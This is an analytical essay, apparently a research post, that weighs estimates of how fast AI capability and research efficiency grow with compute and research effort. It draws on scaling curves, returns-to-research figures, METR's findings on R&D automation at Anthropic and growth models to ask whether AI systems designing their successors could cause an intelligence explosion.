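The estimate comes from comparing two sets of S-shaped curves. On a typical benchmark, AI models go from a score of 10% to 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold. On a typical IQ test question, the share of people who answer correctly goes from 10% to 90% over a range of about 50 IQ points. The author therefore treats a tenfold increase in effective compute as equivalent to 50 IQ points. At this rate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases. Improvements in chips would reach physical limits long before that.

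The IQ curves are for single questions, whereas a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones, often deliberately, so its score rises over a wider range of compute than the success rate on any one question. If the success rate on a single benchmark question rises from 10% to 90% with only a threefold increase in compute, the same reasoning gives 100 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute.

One commenter objects that benchmark curves have this shape by design. Nobody publishes a benchmark that existing models already pass, and designers make benchmarks hard enough that models won't pass them too soon, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI improved. The author replies that the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide only when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so that scale gives the simplest description. This makes the scale convenient, but it doesn't answer the objection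 that the widths come from how benchmarks are designed.

Another commenter compares large models with smaller ones distilled from them, and doubts that the smaller ones seem 30 to 100 IQ points worse. The author replies that distillation gives a model denser feedback than ordinary training, so a distilled model's size is a poor guide to its effective compute. A third commenter asks what an extra IQ point is worth, since its value may rise steeply for some tasks and hardly at all for others. The author agrees that this is hard to estimate.

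Testing AI models directly gives a lower rate than the 50 or so IQ points a year implied by the post's guess. On one set of IQ questions kept offline, so that models were less likely to have seen the answers, the best score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026, or around 15 points a year. The author considers this a lower bound because AI abilities are uneven, and a model that already answers some kinds of question perfectly can raise its total only on the kinds it finds hard. That may be right, but a person's IQ is also a total over many kinds of question, so a measure that leaves out the kinds a model finds hard isn't obviously a better measure of IQ.

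For running compute, the post doubles its rate to 100 points per factor of ten, because under the Chinchilla rule compute per token grows only as the square root of training compute. At that rate, a brain with 10% more computing power would gain 4 points, which matches the 3 or 4 points associated with a 10% larger human brain. The guess behind the rate spans a factor of four, so the match may well be luck.

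### How much of the difference does compute explain?

All of the rates above compare trends over time, in which everything improves together. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the causes. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. They then estimated how scores depend on compute after adjusting for each model's release date and developer.

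Ten times the compute raised the log odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that gets half the questions right would rise to 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. The compute needed therefore grows roughly as the cube of the odds. Each tenfold increase adds fewer percentage points than the one before, so the compute needed grows faster than exponentially with the percentage of correct answers over this range.

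Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Among models by the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after adjusting for compute and release period. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold over the period.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. Algorithmic progress shared by the whole field was worth a factor of 7.5, while the compute used for the top-scoring model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000. I would give the second number less weight, because the top model in the first part of their data is Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already on sale and scores almost 13 points higher on Epoch AI's index. If frontier compute grew fourfold a year, it would have risen only about 16-fold in two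 years. Measured in logarithms, compute would then account for 58% of the combined gain from compute and shared algorithms, compared with 81% if it rose 5,000-fold. The remaining 42% is close to the share of growth in effective compute that Ord attributes to algorithms, about 40%.

### Do better algorithms change the constant or the exponent?

Ord thinks scaling stays just as steep despite algorithmic progress. If quality required exponentially more compute last year, he argues, it still does this year, and only "the constant out the front" is three times smaller. In the cost formula *C* = *a* · *b*^*I*, better algorithms would lower *a* without changing *b*.

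Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs at a range of sizes. The oldest was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can look back directly at any earlier token. They also trained a "retro" Transformer without several of the improvements made since 2017. For each design, they subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and measured how fast the rest fell as compute grew. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

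| Design | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | × 31,000 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | × 2,400 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | × 1,700 |

These factors are much larger than the factor of 49 from the Chinchilla data. The exponent seems to depend on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens, which is another reason not to treat any one figure as universal.

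The later improvements mostly did what Ord describes, and the retro and modern Transformers' exponents differ by only 0.004. But the move from LSTMs to Transformers changed the exponent considerably, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Transformers were 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a gain of about 350 times at 2023 compute levels. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they can account for, measured in logarithms, to the Transformer and the switch from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's, both of which help more at larger scale.

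The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the final runs took three days on eight chips. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were a quarter smaller, the total gain would fall from 3,360 times to 485; if it were a quarter larger, the gain would rise to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The study did not test better training data or reinforcement learning.

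With a better exponent, the compute needed still grows exponentially, but more slowly. If each halving of the reducible loss counts as one step, each step multiplies the compute by 31,000 for an LSTM and by 1,700 for a Transformer. Both *a* and *b* in the formula are lower for the Transformer, and over many steps the lower *b* matters far more. Two steps would multiply an LSTM's compute by nearly a billion and a Transformer's by about 3 million.

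It also complicates the idea of effective compute. A series of ever-larger Transformers of the same design seems to gain 63% in algorithmic efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformers' advantage widens as the runs grow. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series has a fixed twofold gain from using a mixture of experts, with no yearly growth. Some of the threefold yearly gain that Ord credits to algorithms may therefore come from the fourfold growth in compute, in which case the gain would shrink if developers stopped building larger data centers.

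Ord does allow that a new design with a better exponent could bring a sudden jump. People learn to think without reading the whole internet, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible. Such a design might be easy to overlook. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change that greatly improves a large model can look modest in a small test, or even make a small model worse. Finding the design could therefore take large, expensive experiments as well as a good idea.

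## How fast does the research effort behind each improvement grow?

The design cost includes research effort as well as training compute. Before anyone could train a Transformer, researchers had to invent it, and they tried many ideas that didn't work. This effort is harder to measure than compute because nobody counts the ideas and people disagree about whose work to include.

### An equation for ideas

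The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

*dA*/*dt* = *δ* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is the level of technology. Here it can stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a system achieves with a given amount of compute. The left side, *dA*/*dt*, is the rate at which *A* rises. *R* is the research effort at that moment, and *δ* is a constant.

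The exponent *λ*, between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time may both spend a month on the same dead end. If *λ* is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the rate of progress. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times the effort.

The exponent *β* accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* were 0, a staff of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If *β* were 1, it would add the same absolute amount every year, so going from 2 to 4 would take twice as long as going from 1 to 2. Researchers can find each idea only once, and in AI they have already used some of the easy ones. Tadepalli's examples are deleting duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between parameters and training text (the Chinchilla rule).

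We can turn this into a cost. With *λ* at 1, moving every *A* to the left side and adding up over time gives

total research effort = (*A*^*β* − *A*₀^*β*) / (*βδ*)

where *A*₀ is the efficiency at the start. Once *A* is far above *A*₀, the total effort is a power law in efficiency with exponent *β*. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the total by 1.4 if *β* is 0.5, by 2 if *β* is 1 and by 4 if *β* is 2. If *λ* is below 1 and research effort grows at a steady rate, the exponent is *β*/*λ* instead.

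In Jones's equation, research effort can rise steeply with efficiency (*A*), but not exponentially. This limit comes from the form Jones chose, not from evidence about AI. If we replaced *A*^(1−*β*) with *e*^(−*bA*), where *b* is a positive constant, each extra unit of efficiency would make the next one harder by the same factor, and total effort would grow exponentially with *A*. Over a short range of *A*, both versions could fit the data about equally well.

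Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, defend the power law. They expect researchers to find the easiest ideas first, and each idea to improve software by some percentage rather than by a fixed amount. They also point to solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell for several decades by a roughly steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. But they concede that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis.

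### What happened with computer chips

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The paper's best-known figure is for Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the mid-2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor.

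The diminishing returns are less severe than this makes them sound. In those forty-odd years, chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of density. Yudkowsky's example of Intel's research budgets shows the same pattern.

### Returns to research

That ratio is the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, *r* is *λ*/*β*. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less than a doubling of cumulative research, and if *r* is below 1, it takes more. Whether *r* is above or below 1 matters most once AI systems do the research themselves, because doubling their efficiency then also doubles the research they can do.

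To estimate *r*, a researcher needs the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Suppose efficiency quadruples in a year while research effort doubles. Efficiency has doubled twice and research effort has doubled once, so *r* is 2.

Eth and Davidson first collected measurements of how fast AI software becomes more efficient. OpenAI had found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image-recognition systems and every 4 months for programs that play Go. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, while a rougher analysis from another source found that the amount of text users got for a dollar doubled about every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and the 3.6-month figure also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling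 time of about 6 months for both training and running AI, which means efficiency grows fourfold a year.

They relied mainly on Epoch AI for *r*, which Epoch AI estimated by comparing efficiency gains with the growing number of researchers in several fields. The table adds a later estimate for language models by Ho and Whitfill, which Tadepalli reports. The range for chess also comes from Tadepalli. The last column is 2^(1/*r*).

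| Kind of software | *r* | Range | Growth in cumulative research per doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | × 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | × 1.9 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | × 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | | × 1.5 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | × 1.4 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | | × 1.2 |

Only chess has a central estimate below 1. The highest is for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding a way to make a long logical formula true. This problem is NP-hard, like the traveling salesman problem. So researchers can keep finding better ways to solve a problem even if it is extremely hard for computers.

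Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition among the fields Epoch AI studied, and consider the others less relevant to advanced AI. Their best guess is that *r* for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if researchers get no additional compute for experiments.

The research needed for a given gain in capability depends heavily on *r*. By the figures in the previous section, a ten-point gain on Epoch AI's index takes six times as much effective compute. If developers had to get all of that from better software, cumulative research would have to grow 1.6-fold for every ten points if *r* is 4, but 36-fold if *r* is 0.5. The research required grows exponentially with the index score for any value of *r*, because equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of efficiency.

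Eth and Davidson also count a model's new ability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as running twice as many copies would. They admit that this unit is unclear until AI systems can do all the research. They think new abilities have mattered more than making existing ones cheaper, so an estimate based on efficiency alone could miss much of what the research achieved.

### Why the estimates disagree

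Researchers disagree about how fast both efficiency and research effort grow. The next table combines five measures of yearly efficiency gains with two measures of research effort. The first counts staff at the leading AI companies, which Tadepalli estimates have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The second also counts compute for experiments and grows 3.2-fold a year. Each *r* is the logarithm of the efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of the growth in effort.

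| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | *r*, staff only | *r*, staff and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson's figure for AI software | × 4 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| Compute needed to run a model at a fixed GPQA Diamond score | × 3.2 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level | × 2.7 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed level | × 2.5 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
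| Language-model improvements that help equally at every scale | × 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The last row is low because it leaves out improvements that help more in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Someone who expects training runs to keep growing can reasonably count the whole gain. But if compute stopped growing, the low figure might be closer to what researchers could still achieve.

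Some estimates are much higher. Tadepalli uses one analysis of what drives the growth in time horizons that estimates algorithmic progress at 3.6-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold. At the top of that interval, *r* would be 4.2. Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen even faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark, but those declines also reflect cheaper chips, pricing changes and overtraining, so they overstate algorithmic progress.

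The growth in research effort is no easier to estimate. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. Using that rate would make every value in the "staff only" column about four times as high. It would be the better choice if the leading companies depend heavily on ideas from the rest of the sector, rather than getting most of the important ones from their own staff. Headcounts also don't account for any change in researchers' average ability as the field grew.

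The periods also differ, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and some of the efficiency figures go back to 2012. If staff numbers grew more slowly in the earlier years, the table understates *r* in those rows.

Experiment compute grew alongside labor, so an estimate that counts only people overstates their contribution to progress. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of research spending, and that share was growing 3.7-fold a year in dollar terms. Including compute lowers *r* by about a quarter. How much lower *r* would be with a fixed supply of chips depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Whitfill and Wu found that compute and labor substitute for each other easily if they counted all research compute, but not at all if they counted experiments at the largest scale.

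### The laboratories' own measurements

These estimates also count only people as researchers, which was no longer a safe assumption by 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's model research is done by AI. Anthropic sorted this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. As Tadepalli points out, Anthropic hasn't published the list of tasks or their individual ratings.

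The index measures *R*. If AI does a growing share of the work without people doing less, research effort is growing faster than headcount. To tell whether ideas are getting harder to find, we would also need to know how much progress the extra effort brought.

OpenAI said the same month that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also published data on how often its models needed help, which Naam emphasizes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of the year, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was similar to the earlier months.

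Naam compares this with benchmarks. From GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Epoch AI's index, he estimates that the model should succeed at 80% of 4-hour tasks, which are 16 times as long. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he says the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable. The trend could also be flat because researchers choose what to give a model. As models improve, researchers may hand over harder problems that would still take a person 15 minutes, so the data would show little improvement even if the models had become much better at research.

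In 2014 Naam argued from an analogy with chemistry, but he now has data from inside the AI labs. He notes that, on Anthropic's chart, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If that means *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, his estimate is far below the published ones, and only the last row of the table comes close.

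Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that each researcher's total output more than doubled, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, the true figure is lower. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output could have grown less than code output even if ideas didn't become harder to find.

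### METR's visit to Anthropic

The most useful evidence so far comes from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, whose results METR published in November 2026. METR's researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

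Earlier estimates were lower. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The system card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Naam had argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating, which was easier to defend for anyone who could see only the public models.

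METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that METR considers that number uncertain.

A 1.9-fold speedup on the index implies a larger speedup in software progress. In the previous section's figures, effective compute grew 12-fold a year, fourfold from compute and threefold from algorithms. If index points keep the same relation to effective compute, a pace 1.9 times as fast means effective compute grows 112-fold a year. With compute still growing fourfold, algorithms would have to supply a factor of 28. Measured in logarithms, that is about three times the old rate of software progress. This calculation is rough because it applies industry-wide growth rates to one company.

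In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *R*^*λ*/*A*^*β*, where *R* is the combined research effort of people and AI, and *A*^*β* is the difficulty of finding new ideas. For that rate to have tripled, *R*^*λ* must have grown by three times the factor that *A*^*β* did. If *λ* is 1, research effort would have risen sixfold if the difficulty had doubled, and thirtyfold if it had risen tenfold. Nobody has measured the combined effort well enough to tell which of these is closer, so the speedup is consistent with a wide range of values for *β*.

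In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report that May for its small sample and the way it framed the questions, among other problems.

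The benchmark result has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be where AI has improved most. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. This is directly relevant to whether ideas are running out, but METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its conclusion.

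Outsiders can't check much of this, because the data are Anthropic's own and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defended the redactions by arguing that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

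The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at spending instead. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. They may well be right that *β* is above zero, but it was also above zero for computer chips, where research productivity fell 18-fold and *r* was still about 5.

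## What follows when AI systems design their successors?

When people do the research, a company adds researchers by hiring. When AI systems do it, the number of researchers depends on computing power. With a fixed amount of compute, a company can run

number of AI researchers = compute / running cost of one copy

The running cost of today's system therefore affects how fast the company can design the next one.

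### More copies or better ones

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000,000 copies of a model that can do research. Each copy of its successor needs 4 times as many chips, so the company can run only 250,000 copies. Switching to the successor speeds up research only if each copy does more than 4 times as much research as an old one, or does work that no number of old ones could do. The company can also run both models and keep the old one for routine work.

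Now suppose each generation needs 4 times as much compute to run as the last and does 3 times as much research per copy. After five generations the company can run only 977 copies, which do less than a quarter of the research that the original million did. If each generation instead does 5 times as much research per copy, the 977 copies do about three times as much as the original million. In either case, the chips can't run even one copy after ten generations, because 4^10 is slightly more than a million. A fixed supply of compute runs out quickly at this rate unless software also becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves fourfold per generation, the company can keep running a million copies.

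The threshold of 4 assumes that copies don't duplicate each other's work. If the duplication exponent *λ* in Jones's equation is 0.5, a quarter as many copies make progress half as fast, so a successor whose copies each contribute twice as much could make progress as fast as its predecessor.

Tadepalli doubts that adding more researchers can always make up for lower ability. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A large group of weak researchers might do well at testing thousands of settings, but it might never come up with a new kind of network.

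### When each improvement speeds up the next

The simplest equation for this feedback is

*dA*/*dt* = *k* · *A*^*p*

where *A* is the level of AI technology and *k* is a constant. (Ord writes the exponent as *r*, which would clash with the returns to research.) The table shows how *A* grows from a starting level of 1 if *k* is 1 and time is in years.

| *p* | Kind of growth | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years |
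|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 2.3 | 12 | 30 |
| 1 | exponential | 2.7 | 148 | 8,103 |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

In the last row, *A* passes every finite level before the end of the tenth year. The graph has a vertical asymptote, or singularity, at that point. If *p* were 2, the asymptote would come after one year. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to become infinitely capable. An asymptote in a model means that some factor the model leaves out must limit growth before that date.

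Jones's equation takes this form if AI systems do all the research and compute is fixed. Research effort is then proportional to *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of copies that can run. This makes *p* equal to 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is above 1 exactly when the returns to research, *λ*/*β*, are above 1.

In this family of equations, all growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this isn't true in general, using

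*dA*/*dt* = *k* · *A* · log(*A*)

With a suitable *k*, this equation makes *A* square itself every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. *A* eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite on every date. Research could grow this way if *A* is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of *A*.

To find out whether a curve has an asymptote, add up the time that each gain takes. If *A* grows at a rate *f*(*A*), a small gain *dA* takes a time of *dA*/*f*(*A*), and the time needed to reach infinity is

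*t*\* = ∫ *dA*/*f*(*A*), from the starting level to infinity

If the total time is finite, there is an asymptote. For *f*(*A*) = *A*², with *A* starting at 1, the total time is one year. For *f*(*A*) = *A* · log(*A*), it grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

Because the integral covers the whole curve, measurements over a short range can't settle the question. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, *A* would grow roughly as *e*^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, and would never become infinite. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is evidence of feedback, but it can't show how capability will grow in the long run.

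### The time from one generation to the next

These equations assume that every gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, a system can help with the next one only after it has been designed, trained and tested. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and including it changes the results a great deal.

If *A* grows continuously at the rate *dA*/*dt* = *A*², it goes from 1 to infinity in a year. If the gain of *A*² arrives only once a year, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but *A* can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time, however large each finite step is.

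The generation time therefore has to approach zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. Ord credits an early example to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. If the researchers are AI systems running on the chips they improve, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take four years. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n* years, the total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. The size of each improvement matters much less, because adding one unit per generation is enough for an asymptote if generation times shrink fast enough.

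If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. But the fiftieth would have to take about a day, and the hundredth about eight minutes, including design, training and testing.

Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to get generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. These times are illustrations rather than measurements. Redesigning the scaffold is the fastest loop, but it would probably run out of improvements soon because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

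In evolution, better brains took longer to grow, which lengthened the time between generations. AI developers can shorten the time between models by making training more efficient, but any gain they use for speed can't also go toward capability. If training becomes four times as efficient, they can train an equally capable model in a quarter of the time, or use four times the effective compute in the same time.

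Growth can be very fast even if generation time has a lower limit. If *A* doubles every generation and a generation takes six months, *A* grows fourfold a year. If AI then cuts the generation time to one month and no further, *A* grows 4,096-fold a year. Growth would be faster than exponential while the generations got shorter, then exponential again at a higher rate. Ord finds this pattern plausible and expects the curve to level off eventually. He also warns that even a constant tenfold speedup, without further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year.

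### Does exponential cost rule out acceleration?

Suppose capability is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so each extra unit of capability requires ten times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, capability rises by one unit a year. If effective compute is squared every year, from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million, capability doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Capability then grows exponentially, even though each extra unit still requires ten times as much effective compute.

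Ord points out that if effective compute has an asymptote, so does capability, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But taking the logarithm can make the asymptote almost irrelevant. Suppose effective compute starts at 10 and follows the curve 50/(5 − *t*), which becomes infinite after five years. Capability, as the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, starts at 1 and reaches only 4.3 a day before the end and 9.2 a second before. No generation of AI systems could be short enough to use the rest of the curve.

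Effective compute won't grow this fast by itself, so the calculation must include the research. The next table gives a worked example that assumes the chips are fixed and no effort is duplicated. In every row, *A* is effective compute and capability is log(*A*), so the effective compute required grows exponentially with capability.

| Research per year is proportional to | Each unit of research raises *A* by | Growth of *A* | Growth of capability |
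|---|---|---|---|
| capability | a fixed amount | *k* · log(*A*) | slows down, roughly as the logarithm of time |
| capability | a fixed percentage | *k* · *A* · log(*A*) | exponential |
| effective compute | a fixed amount | *k* · *A* | linear |
| effective compute | a fixed percentage | *k* · *A*² | reaches an asymptote |

The first row matches Naam's exponential case, in which research output rises only as fast as capability. The third and fourth rows also include the effect of running more copies, since ten times the effective compute can run ten times as many researchers of the same ability. In Jones's equation, *β* is 1 in the first and third rows and 0 in the second and fourth.

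So exponential cost rules out acceleration only in combination with other assumptions, such as those in the first row. If the returns to research are exactly 1 and copies count fully, capability rises at a steady pace, as in the third row. If the returns are higher, its growth eventually accelerates.

Counting copies fully is a strong assumption, though. Ord notes that many recent models of an intelligence explosion define *A* as efficiency, so the number of AI researchers grows rather than their intelligence. He calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labor explosion". He thinks it may be a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also work on becoming smarter. But even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kinds of AI system good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and many important problems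 don't have such answers.

### Efficiency and capability both have to improve

Tadepalli models research as many different tasks and separates AI's capability from its efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks, and the tasks are complements, so doing a huge amount of one can't fully make up for doing little of another.

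If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. Under Tadepalli's main estimate of how well tasks substitute for one another, AI that can do 90% of the tasks could raise output to at most about 370 times what the human staff could produce alone, even with unlimited compute. If AI can do only 50% of the tasks, the limit is about 6 times. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, the limits would be 10 times and 2 times, respectively.

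If only AI's capability improves, a company spreads the same number of AI researchers over more tasks. With 1,000 people and enough compute for the equivalent of 9,000 researchers, it can never do more research than 10,000 researchers would, however many tasks AI learns.

For progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff, both of these ratios have to be above 1:

- efficiency returns: growth of efficiency / growth of research effort
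- capability returns: shrinkage of the human-only share of tasks / ((1 − *σ*) × growth of research effort)

Here *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another, with 0 meaning not at all. A higher *σ* makes the second condition easier to meet. The growth rates are in logarithms.

Tadepalli averages four earlier estimates of efficiency growth and gets 0.92 a year in natural log units, or about 2.5-fold. Research staff grew by 0.86 a year on the same scale. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is therefore 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

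Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon to estimate capability returns. In the data used, the horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023, and about 46% of that growth came from better software. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

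Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values from the plausible range of every input.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. No simulations accelerate in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% do in the fifth with the fastest.

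Small choices move the efficiency returns across the threshold. Dropping the very low estimate for improvements that help equally at every scale, while keeping the relative weights of the other three, raises the returns from 1.07 to 1.26. Counting compute for experiments as part of research effort lowers them to 0.80.

The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. The figure of 60% comes from fitting a curve to only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. Fitting the curve to the 27 tasks that take people more than one hour lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. If tasks also can't substitute for one another, the returns fall to about 0.5. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring.

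Returns barely above 1 would bring a slow acceleration. In the simple growth equation, with *λ* at 1 and efficiency already growing 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate takes about eight years to double if returns are 1.07, and about one year if they are 2. If AI fully automated the research, growth could start at a much higher rate, which would shorten both times.

Tadepalli's model assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it doesn't describe fully automated research. The model treats an AI that becomes better than any person at choosing research directions as only more efficient, which leaves out a possible source of much faster progress. The model also runs in continuous time, so sustained acceleration always ends in an asymptote. With a minimum generation time, the same two conditions would still produce acceleration, but no asymptote. Finally, the model uses compute only to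 run AI researchers, so they never have to wait for an experiment.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI systems that do research need compute both to think of ideas and to test them. If every idea needs a large test, millions of these systems would soon be waiting for chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing experiments, using the elasticity of substitution between research labor and research compute. If the elasticity is above 1, each can replace the other fairly easily, and an explosion with fixed compute is possible if the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly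 implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed human staff.

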